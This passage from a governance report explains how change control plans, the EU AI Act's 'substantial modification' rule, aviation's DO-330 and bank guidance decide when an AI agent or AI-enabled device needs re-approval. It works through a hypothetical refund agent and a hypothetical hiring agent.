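Paulsen and colleagues report more specific exclusions, which come from draft guidance for all kinds of devices. A plan is generally unsuitable for extending a device to a new group of patients, selling a prescription device over the counter, or making a change that may need new clinical data. It is also unsuitable for fixing a safety problem or a recalled device. Such a repair responds to something that went wrong, so the maker could hardly have specified it, or a convincing test for it, in the original application.

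Changes too small to need a new application don't belong in a plan; the maker just records them. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application, so a maker can't loosen a pass mark after seeing a disappointing result.

If a change fails its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and must not implement the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without that restriction, a maker could repeat a noisy test until it passed. A bad change with a 5% chance of passing each test would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

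A maker that goes ahead with a change without following its plan generally puts an illegal product on the market, and FDA can seize the devices or seek a court order. The maker does not have to make every change the plan lists.

### A patient monitor that learns to predict

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care. It reads signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker's plan includes retraining the software on more data to reduce false alarms.

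Write *s*<sub>0</sub> and *f*<sub>0</sub> for the original device's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, and *s*′ and *f*′ for those of the retrained version. The plan requires statistical evidence that

*f*′ < *f*<sub>0</sub> and *s*′ > *s*<sub>0</sub> − *z*

where *z* is a margin set in the plan. FDA leaves the values as letters, but a real plan should give numbers. The maker collects data and retrains the model as the protocol prescribes, and the new version meets both conditions. It then updates the label and informs users. The plan listed the change and the maker followed the protocol, so it needs no new application, only a record of the change.

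In another version of the example, retraining leaves both rates unchanged but lets the model predict instability before it begins. If the maker wants to advertise this ability, it needs a new application, because the plan doesn't mention such a change or include a method for testing predictions. The unchanged rates aren't evidence that the monitor can predict instability accurately.

A listed change can also need a new application if the maker departs from the protocol. FDA's example is software that recommends ventilator settings. The maker retrains it for a patient group named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had specified, so it hasn't done the test that FDA agreed to.

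The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, used such a plan to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The maker also had to show that the new version was no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

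### How many devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%).

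The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the lower one. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA cleared in 2025. Those 22 and the 28 from 2024 already make 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. Inconsistent public records may partly explain the discrepancy, since FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34. The review also counts 170 devices with plans across all fields of medicine, but that total appears to include devices without AI.

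Most of the changes in the radiology plans involve retraining the algorithm on new data, making it compatible with more equipment, or optimising it. These are similar to the examples in FDA's guidance, and the maker chooses whether to make them.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect unidentified barriers. But their count doesn't show how many makers wanted to update their models and so had a use for a plan. A more likely barrier is the need to predict changes. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to bring PCCPs into EU device law, objects that they cover only changes a maker can anticipate when it applies, and makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate theirs.

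Outsiders also learn little about the plans. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans they examined had all the elements they looked for reported publicly: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. The radiology review found no continuous performance monitoring and no drift threshold for retraining in any public summary. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital that buys the device can't tell.

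### Turning a plan into decisions

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) criticises the rules for leaving the hardest choices to the maker. The rules don't specify which measurements should lead to an update or a rollback, which values are acceptable, how to detect drift, or what records to keep. The paper's program, also called AEGIS, makes these choices explicit. After each retraining, it approves the new model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. A separate alarm indicates whether the model already in use is at risk.

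In a trial on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the original model had a sensitivity of 0.723 and one retrained version scored 0.702. The retrained version was above the fixed minimum of 0.66, but AEGIS sent it to clinicians because its sensitivity had dropped by 0.021, more than the 0.015 allowed. When the researchers fed AEGIS badly corrupted data, it rejected the new model and also raised an alarm about the old one.

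Afdideh and colleagues built these cases to produce each kind of decision and chose the thresholds for illustration. The trial therefore shows that a program can apply such a plan consistently, but not where the thresholds should be. AEGIS also measures drift only in the incoming data. It would miss a change in what the same data imply about a patient, which is similar to a refund tool starting to count in cents.

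### A plan for the refund agent

The retailer can write a plan in the same form. Suppose it has approved the agent based on a certificate for the $500 limit and tests of the rules that exist only in the model's instructions, such as asking for a reason before offering a refund. The plan below, with illustrative numbers, permits two changes.

| | Replace the model | Accept a new optional argument |
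|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | A newer fixed snapshot from the same provider, with the same instructions and tools | The payment provider adds one or more optional arguments to `process_refund` and changes nothing else in its input schema |
| Data | 5,000 simulated conversations that the staff who write the instructions have not seen | The saved and new tool lists, and 59 refund amounts picked at random |
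| Change to the agent | The snapshot's name | A rule that refuses any call that sets a new argument |
| Pass marks | Rule-breaking less than 1 percentage point above the originally approved model's, and completed refunds less than 2 points below, both with 95% confidence intervals | No permitted request sets a new argument or exceeds $500; the policy still permits every request it permitted before; all 59 test refunds pay the right amount in dollars |
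| Update | Switch a tenth of conversations for a week, then the rest | Keep the tool suspended until every test has passed |

For the replacement model, let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the share of conversations in which the original model broke a rule, *p*′ the new model's share and *n* the number of conversations for each. The new model passes the test of rule-breaking if

*p*′ − *p*<sub>0</sub> + 1.96√(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n* + *p*′(1 − *p*′)/*n*) < 0.01

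Suppose the original model broke a rule in 3.0% of conversations and the new model does so in 3.2%. With 5,000 conversations, the left side is 0.0088 and the new model passes. With 1,000, it would be 0.017 and the new model would fail, because a test that small can't rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. The retailer should therefore set the margin and the number of conversations together. It should also keep the original model's results, because the provider may retire that snapshot before the next comparison.

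The new `currency` argument requires mostly proof. Cedar's analysis can show that no permitted request sets `currency` or exceeds $500. The 59 test refunds, made on the provider's test service without `currency`, check that the server still treats the amount as dollars. They would probably catch a fault that affected one refund in twenty.

The retailer can approve the form of the rule about `currency` in advance, "refuse any call that sets this argument", and fill in the argument's name when the provider publishes the new schema. It can't submit the rule to AgentCore until the provider adds the argument.

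The plan does not cover connecting `refund_to_gift_card`, the tool that could take a customer's total refunds past $1,000. The plan's tests examine only payments through `process_refund`, so an agent could pass them all and still overpay by gift card. The new tool needs separate approval, as does the monitor's new ability to predict.

An impact assessment would show that the permitted changes can cause a problem in combination. A new model might read about the `currency` argument in the tool's definition and fill it in on every call, and the policy would then refuse every refund. Each change could have passed its own test if the retailer tested the new model before the argument was added and tested the argument with the old model. The retailer should therefore retest refund completion with the current model and tool list after either change.

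### Changes that other companies make

A device maker plans its changes and decides when they take effect. The retailer can do both for its model, at least while the provider offers fixed snapshots, but its tools belong to someone else. The table compares the two changes in the plan with a hidden change:

| | New model snapshot | New optional argument | Tool switches from dollars to cents |
|---|---|---|---|
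| Can the retailer describe the change beforehand? | Yes | As a type of change | Only if someone has thought of it |
| Can it fix tests and pass marks beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but nothing announces when to run them |
| Do the tests finish before the change takes effect? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it keep the old version if a test fails? | Yes, until the provider retires it | No | No |

Device makers also depend on other companies' products, and they can still plan for changes in them. In another of FDA's examples, software that analyses pictures of skin lesions works with one camera, and the plan lets the maker extend it to smartphones. The maker specifies the minimum quality of the camera and the performance that the software must reach with it, so it doesn't have to name the phones. The retailer can likewise specify what any new version of `process_refund` has to satisfy without predicting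 what that version will look like.

But the maker of the skin software tests a phone before telling doctors they can use it. A payment provider can change its server overnight, and by morning the agent is calling a tool the retailer hasn't tested. The retailer's plan therefore needs an instruction that a device maker can usually do without, covering the time between a change and the retailer's test of it. For visible changes, the instruction can be to suspend the tool as soon as the published schema differs from the saved one.

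If a change fails its test under a PCCP, the maker abandons it and patients keep the device that FDA approved. But if the provider's new version of the refund tool fails, the retailer can't keep the approved version, because it no longer exists. AEGIS reports this situation with both a rejection and an alarm, meaning that the new configuration is unacceptable and the old one is no longer safe to rely on. The retailer therefore needs a fallback it controls, such as staff who issue refunds by hand.

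Hidden changes are the hardest for this model to handle, because a protocol that starts only when someone announces a change will miss them. Regular testing can help catch them. In its guidance, FDA asks makers what will trigger a performance evaluation and offers fixed intervals as one possibility. The retailer could make a few refunds on the test service every morning and compare its real refunds with its bank records every evening, which would limit how long a switch to cents goes unnoticed.

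Approving changes in advance helps because tools can change within days, as the AWS documentation tool did, and a committee can't meet that often. If the committee has already agreed on the tests and pass marks, software can run the tests and restore the tool within minutes. FDA is willing to consider device changes that software implements automatically, though it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

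The retailer also has no regulator like the FDA to approve its plan. If the team that runs the agent writes its own plan, it can relax a pass mark when a test fails. Someone outside the team should approve the plan and any later revision, and the agent should record which version each change relied on. This gives the retailer some of the discipline of a PCCP, although no regulator enforces it.

### What drug developers keep from older validation

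Drug companies have long had to validate the computer systems they use in research and clinical trials. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) adapt that practice to AI agents. They reviewed 113 sources, mapped the existing rules and standards, and interviewed 18 specialists. They found the existing rules fairly strong on defining the intended use, classifying risk, protecting data, and monitoring and controlling change, and VITAL keeps all of these. As in a PCCP, the approval covers a stated use, and the amount of evidence depends on the risk.

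The framework has four layers. The company describes what the agent is for, what it must not do and how risky the task is. It then puts basic controls in place, tests how the agent behaves, and keeps records that let an auditor reconstruct what happened. The risk level determines how closely the company monitors the agent and which changes require revalidation.

Older validation relies on scripts, in which a tester enters a prepared input and checks for the expected output. That works poorly for an agent that may take different steps each time. VITAL therefore examines the whole sequence of searches, tool calls and handovers as well as the final answer. In one example, an agent ranks hospitals for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past recruitment figures, but the handover between them omits each hospital's current capacity.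 The ranking is therefore misleading even though each component did its own job. A proof about single tool calls wouldn't detect this error either.

Burugupalli and colleagues also assess a task's risk before counting any controls, so a task does not qualify as low-risk just because a human reviews it. They then test the review as part of the workflow. For the refund agent, that would mean checking whether a manager who must approve large refunds notices a wrong one.

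Most of the evidence for VITAL concerns its design. The researchers applied it to four drug-development tasks, including choosing trial sites and responding when recruitment falls behind. They have not yet established whether different assessors would reach the same conclusions about the same agent, and they call for studies of this.

Their most useful addition for the retailer is a distinction between nominal and effective autonomy. Nominal autonomy covers the actions the intended workflow permits. Effective autonomy covers everything the agent could plausibly do with its tools, passwords and network connections if a control failed. If the refund agent's password for looking up old transactions also allows payments, its effective autonomy includes making payments. A change plan that lists only models and tools would miss this, so the retailer should add new credentials to the changes its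 plan excludes.

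## When a changed system counts as a new one in law and aviation

No regulator has to approve a change plan for the refund agent, but EU law specifies when changes to some other agents require a new assessment. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include those that rank job applicants or judge a person's creditworthiness. The company that sells such a system under its own name, called the provider, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

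The refund agent is probably not high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's transparency rules, and counts them as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. But suppose the retailer also buys an agent that ranks applicants for shop jobs. It reads CVs, calls another company's tool to check qualifications, and books interviews. The Act doesn't define "agent", but this one meets its definition of an AI system, and recruitment is on the high-risk list.

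### The definition, clause by clause

The definition of a substantial modification is point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3*. It has four conditions:

1. There is a change to an AI system.
2. The change comes after the provider has put the system on the market or into service.
3. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
4. As a result, the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements "is affected", or its intended purpose is no longer the one the provider assessed.

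The third condition gives the provider some control over which later changes count as foreseen. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. If the vendor assesses the hiring agent with one named model, replacing that model is an unforeseen change, but it may be a foreseen one if the assessment covers any model that meets stated accuracy limits. The word "foresee" can also cover changes made by other people, which a provider cannot plan.

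The requirements in the fourth condition include risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. On a literal reading, "affected" can cover improvements, so an update that makes the agent more accurate could count. Schnurr compares this with the narrower test in the EU's Blue Guide, the general guidance on product rules, which is whether a change creates a new kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is wider than the definition, since it includes any change that "may affect" compliance.

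Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The vendor could therefore change the purpose without editing any code, for example by advertising the hiring agent for decisions about promoting employees.

Under Recital 128, a substantially modified system should count as a new AI system. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment even if the current customer keeps using the system. For hiring and credit systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. The Blue Guide lets companies keep test results for aspects that the modification doesn't affect, much like incremental reverification. If the retailer makes the modification instead of the vendor, the retailer becomes the provider and has to do the assessment.

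### Changes fixed in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that the provider of a hiring or credit system approves its own plan.

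Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Replacing an agent's model by hand doesn't fit that description, so a vendor that does this would do better to rely on the third condition of the definition, which excludes foreseen changes for every kind of system. A provider should also check the current wording of Article 43. According to a notice on the Commission's page, a 2026 law has amended the article and the page still shows the older text.

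### When the duties start

That law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

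The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the requirements for them. It did not directly postpone Article 43, which is in a different section. But until the postponed sections apply, there are no high-risk systems for Article 43 to cover and no requirements to assess them against.

In the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on sale before the starting date only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". If one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

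The ordinary definition of a substantial modification wouldn't work for these older systems, because they never had an initial assessment in which anyone could have foreseen a change. If the vendor launches its hiring agent in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, the exemption could let the retailer use the agent for years without any assessment, even if the qualification tool the agent calls changes every month.

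### A new model or a new tool

In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of a hiring system installs a newer version of the underlying model, which significantly changes the accuracy of the system's predictions. Accuracy is one of the requirements, so this is a substantial modification unless the vendor's first assessment allowed for it. Schnurr thinks the exception for learning systems might also apply, but that is hard to reconcile with the recital's description of learning as automatic.

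Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. Or the retailer might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, which changes who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data.

Schnurr includes new external tools and revised system prompts among the changes that can affect compliance. The effect of a new tool depends on what it lets the agent do. A second calendar for booking interviews probably changes nothing that the vendor assessed. A tool that sends rejection emails before anyone has read the ranking weakens human oversight, which is a requirement. A tool that fetches attendance records so that the agent can rank existing staff for promotion also changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr considers a similar change,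 combined with a new feature that analyses applicants' videos, likely to be a substantial modification.

### A tool that changes behind the same name

Suppose the company that runs the qualification tool starts scoring foreign degrees lower. The tool's name and schema stay the same, and neither the vendor nor the retailer does anything. The hiring agent now ranks applicants with those degrees lower, which may affect its compliance with the requirements on accuracy and bias. It's hard to tell whether the first condition is met, because it isn't clear that anyone has changed the AI system.

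The argument against treating the qualification tool as part of the hiring agent rests on another definition in Article 3. "Input data" includes data that a system acquires directly and uses to produce its output. On this reading, the outside tool's score is input, just as the CVs are, and the agent remains the same system when its input changes.

The case for counting changes that the provider did not make starts with Recital 128, which gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance. An operating system is usually another company's product, so the Act's idea of a system evidently extends beyond the provider's own code. Article 25(4) supports the same reading by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of tools, services and components that are "used in or integrated into" it. The word "foreseen" would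 also add little if only the provider's own changes counted.

Neither reading is clearly right. The argument from input data is fairly strong for a tool that only returns facts, but weaker for one that carries out the agent's decisions. If the email tool began sending rejections immediately instead of holding them for review, the agent's effects on applicants would change even though its input stayed the same. A vendor can reduce the uncertainty by listing each outside tool in its technical documentation as part of the assessed system, along with the tool behaviour the system relies on.

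Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients under a change plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. The second system now receives scores with a different meaning from those it was tested on, and its alarms may become less reliable. Each system might pass the legal test even though the two together have become more dangerous. Schnurr concludes that it isn't obvious where the modification occurred or who is responsible for it.

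If the tool's change counts, the hiring agent became a new system on the day of the change, possibly without anyone knowing, and needs a new assessment. Otherwise, the old assessment stands, but the vendor still has to monitor the agent in use and correct it when it no longer meets the requirements.

In either case, the vendor has to find out about the change. The written agreement under Article 25(4) is a natural place to require the tool's supplier to give notice of changes, and the Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines.

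### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

Akhtyamov's simulated lender is a test case for the exception for learning systems. Software edits an agent's instructions and tool use while the model stays fixed. The agent automatically adapts how it carries out its functions, which is what Recital 128 means by learning, though an engineer might not call it that because no weights change. Akhtyamov relates the design to Article 43(4), but no supervisor has reviewed that interpretation.

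The exception then depends on what it means to determine a change in advance. In the simulation, the software chose from a fixed list of edits, which the provider could include in the technical documentation. If a language model writes new instructions freely, the provider has no such list and could set only limits, such as which parts of the instructions the model may edit and which tests every edit must pass. Schnurr's reading could allow this, since changes from continuous learning may be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The text of Article 43(4) is stricter, because it refers to the changes themselves as well as to their effect on performance.

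An agent might also rewrite itself in a way that gives it a new use, for instance by starting to rank current staff. The Act defines the intended purpose by the provider's documents, which the agent hasn't edited. A related rule makes a company responsible for turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that this rule fits badly when the purpose emerges from what the agent does, without anyone having decided on it.

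Akhtyamov's log records every edit the software makes, but it can't record changes the provider makes to the model itself. Akhtyamov lists this as a threat the design does not address. In law, such changes raise the same problem as the qualification tool.

### Different tests for the same system

*Article 96* requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which Schnurr described in June 2026 as still to come. Researchers have meanwhile proposed different ways of deciding which changes matter.

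Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, treats the problem as one of identity over time. Write *F*(*t*) for the function the system is designed for at time *t*, *P*(*t*) for the set of requirements that define when it works properly, and *L*(*t*) for a score that sums up how well it meets them. It is the same system at two times if

*F*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = *F*(*t*<sub>2</sub>), *P*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = *P*(*t*<sub>2</sub>) and *L*(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = *L*(*t*<sub>2</sub>)

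Ferrario applies this test to software that sorts emergency patients by priority. After a respiratory disease outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but by Ferrario's test it is a different one, unless the provider had fixed the changes in advance and the overall score holds up.

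This test applies wherever a change comes from. If the qualification tool made the hiring agent less accurate and the agent's score fell, the agent would count as a different system, whether or not the tool is part of it. The test's weakness is that it relies on a single score. Taken literally, it means that any change in the score, even an improvement, makes the system a different one. A loss of fairness could also go unnoticed if a gain in accuracy cancelled it out. Ferrario presents the test as a way of thinking about audits and has not validated it as a compliance procedure.

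Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that the legal test is too coarse for the people who use a system. A doctor learns over months when to trust a program's warnings. An update can then change the warnings so that the doctor's experience no longer applies, yet require no new assessment because the change stays within what the provider assessed. Updates to software that the system depends on can also cause this problem. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about changes above a set threshold, because users who heard about every change would stop paying attention. For the hiring agent, this would mean telling recruiters that scores for foreign degrees had shifted, even if the law did not require it.

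Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so it hardly matters whether the drift is also a substantial modification. They recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The vendor would have to include the qualification tool in that inventory under either reading of the definition.

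Schnurr is the most concerned about too many reassessments, because providers might put off improving their systems if routine updates counted as substantial modifications. Schnurr would leave such updates outside the rule and suggests checking periodically whether many small ones have added up to a substantial modification. The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule, though the publisher says they are not responsible for the content. The periodic check would at least limit the risk of a narrow rule, and unlike a rule that applies only when someone reports a change, it could also detect changes in outside tools.

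### How aviation requalifies a software tool

Aviation has a rule that deals with surroundings directly. DO-330 is a standard for software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software, such as a program that checks code. A "tool" here is the engineers' own instrument, which they must qualify before relying on its results, and not a function that an AI agent calls. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises when a tool needs qualifying again:

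1. If nothing has changed, the engineers can reuse the tool. The version, the operational environment, the operating requirements, the required level of qualification and the supporting records must all be the same as before.
2. If only the environment has changed, they can reuse the tool if they show that the new environment is equivalent and the operating requirements still apply.
3. If the tool itself has changed, they must requalify it, after an analysis of which parts of the earlier qualification remain valid.

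Requalification depends on whether the change affects the link between the tool's output and the certification objective that the output supports, not on the size of the change. In the third case, the analysis may therefore find nothing to redo.

Rewording a tool's description doesn't affect the link between "allow" and the $500 limit in the refund policy, but switching from cents to dollars breaks it.

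Applied by analogy to the hiring agent, DO-330 gives a clearer answer than the Act in the case of the qualification tool:

| Change | EU test | DO-330 by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | New assessment if the vendor didn't foresee it and it affects compliance | The system has changed, so analyse the impact |
| New tool for the agent | New assessment if unforeseen and it affects compliance or the purpose | The system has changed, so analyse the impact |
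| Outside tool changes behind the same name | Unclear whether the system has changed | The environment has changed, so show that it is equivalent |
| Agent rewrites its instructions | Exempt if the provider fixed the changes in advance | The system has changed, so analyse the impact |

The EU test first requires a change "to an AI system", so the vendor must decide what counts as part of the system before applying the rest of the test. DO-330 treats the environment as a separate condition, so a change in the qualification tool requires some action whether the tool belongs to the agent or to its surroundings.

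DO-330 and the Act also place the burden of proof differently. Under DO-330, a change of environment ends the old qualification unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent, whereas under the Act the old assessment remains valid unless the change meets all four conditions. A vendor that can't tell whether a new scoring method matters would have to stop relying on its approval under DO-330 but could continue relying on it under the Act.

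DO-330 still depends on someone noticing the change. Aircraft engineers generally know when they have moved a tool to a different computer, while the retailer may not know that another company has updated its server.

Zietsman offers the comparison only as an analogy, and proposes it for the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts, not the systems themselves. Aviation authorities have found that their software standards fit machine learning badly, because the link between a model's requirements and its behaviour is statistical. This is less of a problem for a verified policy, which always gives the same answer to the same request.

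### US banking guidance leaves agents out

In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a framework that US banks widely used to approve and monitor models. It required banks to document their models, have them independently validated, and monitor them against defined thresholds. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, and two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued parallel documents. According to Akhtyamov, the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI models from its scope.

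A lender that uses the same agent in the EU and the US therefore faces very different rules. In the EU, judging a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 a substantial modification will require a new assessment. In the US, SR 26-2 doesn't specify when a change to the agent requires new validation, but lending and consumer-protection laws still apply to the lender's decisions, however it makes them.

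The exclusion may also split a single system, as in the hospital problem, leaving one part under supervision and the other outside it. An ordinary statistical credit-scoring model presumably remains within the guidance, even when an agent calls it as a tool. The bank would then validate a new version of the scoring model, but the guidance wouldn't require it to check how the agent uses the new scores. A bank can close this gap by voluntarily applying its validation rules to the agent, and it should check for newer guidance before relying on the exclusion.

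## Choosing what triggers recertification

US bank regulators have left AI agents out of their guidance on models, so a bank has to decide for itself when an agent's approval lapses, and the retailer is in the same position. Software can rerun a proof in seconds, but recertification also needs people to judge whether the agent as a whole still meets its requirements, and they can't do that continuously. The organisation therefore has to choose which dates or events void a certificate or require a review.

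| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date, such as the first day of each quarter | Anything the review can find, including changes nobody announced | Everything until the next review | A full review each time, even if nothing has changed |
| A detected change, such as a new input schema | Changes in whatever the company watches, often before the agent is affected | Hidden changes, and changes in anything nobody watches | Watching every tool, model, password and rule, and sorting out the harmless changes |
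| A measured breach of an assumption, such as a refund that pays the wrong amount | Hidden changes from any source, once they affect something the company measures | Assumptions nobody measures, and new powers the agent hasn't used yet | Building the monitors, and often one or more bad actions before the alarm |

If the payment provider adds the `currency` argument, a schema comparison detects the change before the agent's next call, while a payment monitor detects nothing unusual until the agent refunds somebody in pounds. If the provider switches from dollars to cents, only the payment monitor detects the change, and only once the first refund goes out. If the finance department lowers the limit to $300, neither check detects it, so the retailer depends on a notice from the department or on the next scheduled review.

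Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe an aerospace company whose legal department built an agent that began to handle sensitive work. Someone asked who would be alerted if it stopped working correctly, and nobody could answer. They propose checking agents on a schedule and after relevant changes, including checking whether each agent still has a valid owner. They note that frequent checks find faults sooner but cost more and produce more noise, so they would make the checks stricter for more critical agents.

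### How long a certificate is stale between reviews

Suppose that relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate *r*, that each makes the certificate stale, and that nobody notices until a review every *T* days. The chance that no change has arrived *t* days after a review is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. Averaging this from 0 to *T* gives the share of time for which the certificate is current. The share for which it is stale is therefore

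1 − (1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>)/(*rT*)

With an average of one relevant change a month, the formula gives:

| Review | Share of time stale |
|---|---|
| Yearly | 92% |
| Quarterly | 68% |
| Monthly | 37% |
| Weekly | 11% |
| Daily | 2% |

For short intervals, the share is close to *rT*/2 because a change arrives on average halfway between two reviews. Keeping the share below 5% would require a review about every three days.

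These figures are illustrative, since no study has measured *r* for a policy certificate. The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that changes arrive independently and never cancel each other out, and that each review is instantaneous and finds every change. Real changes often arrive together in a release. If the same number came in batches of four, every four months on average, a quarterly review would leave the certificate stale 30% of the time instead of 68%. But a review that misses hidden changes would leave it stale for longer than the formula predicts.

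The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of combining scheduled reviews with the other triggers. Suppose the retailer detects nine in ten relevant changes immediately and deals with them at once. Scheduled reviews then have to catch only the remaining tenth, so *r* falls to 0.1 a month and a quarterly review leaves the certificate stale about 14% of the time. That is nearly as good as a weekly review with no detection, and it needs 4 full reviews a year instead of 52.

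### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, combines a date with a list of changes. Each profile states that an agent works reliably within an operating boundary, which has four parts:

- **Autonomy tier.** The tiers run from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval at the time and software blocks anything out of bounds.
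- **Operational design domain.** This is the setting the agent is meant for, including its task, data, customers and jurisdiction.
- **Action classes.** The profile lists which of twelve classes the agent may use and which it may not. They range from reading data to moving funds and creating other agents.
- **Control envelope.** These are the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs.

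The refund agent would be at tier T4 in the customer refunds domain. It would have permission to look up orders and pay refunds, but not to change its own access. Its control envelope would include the gateway and the $500 policy.

A test can show that any part of the claim is false. For example, a profile may put an agent at tier T2, where a person approves every material action. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything without considering it, the agent is really operating at T3.

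A profile lasts for a fixed period or until a listed change occurs, whichever comes first. The period is one month in the draft's two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime. With one relevant change a month, expiry alone would leave a profile stale 37% of the time, so the list has to provide most of the protection. The list includes new access, new models and the other changes described earlier, as well as use in a new domain and a change of owner. Software can check the changes it detects against this list.

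The draft requires a profile system to sort changes into those that void the profile, those that need a partial retest and those with no effect. The retailer might decide that a password allowing direct payments voids the refund agent's profile, that the `currency` argument requires a retest of the policy and the refund tool, and that a new invoice format from the provider has no effect. But the draft does not specify how to sort changes in general. For a proof, the retailer can use the rules for comparing schemas and contracts, but it has no comparable rule for deciding which behavioural tests a new model invalidates.

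Many banks build their agents on a shared platform. BNY, for example, reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. Under the proposal, the platform has a baseline profile that states the limits on what any agent built on it can do, and each agent's profile refers to that baseline. If even one agent exceeds those limits, the baseline is false and every profile that relies on it is void.

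This rule makes sense because a fault in a shared password template affects every agent that uses it, though no single agent's profile would reveal the pattern. But it also means that thousands of a bank's agents could lose their approval in a day. The draft limits the damage by requiring platforms to track which agents use which components, so that an update to one skill voids only the profiles that depend on it. A material change to the platform's core still voids them all. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works in practice, and the draft names compiling profiles for real agents as the next step.

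### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

A test report can be genuine, recent and correct about the conditions it covered, yet not apply to the conditions the agent faces today. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, builds a system called ACCA around this distinction. A piece of evidence *e* supports the agent's powers at time *t* only if

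Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where *X*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current state of the agent and its surroundings.

Suppose a company tested a trading agent while prices were fairly steady and buyers were easy to find, and then the market crashed. The agent's model, tools and passwords haven't changed. The test report still accurately describes the test, but it no longer justifies letting the agent trade alone.

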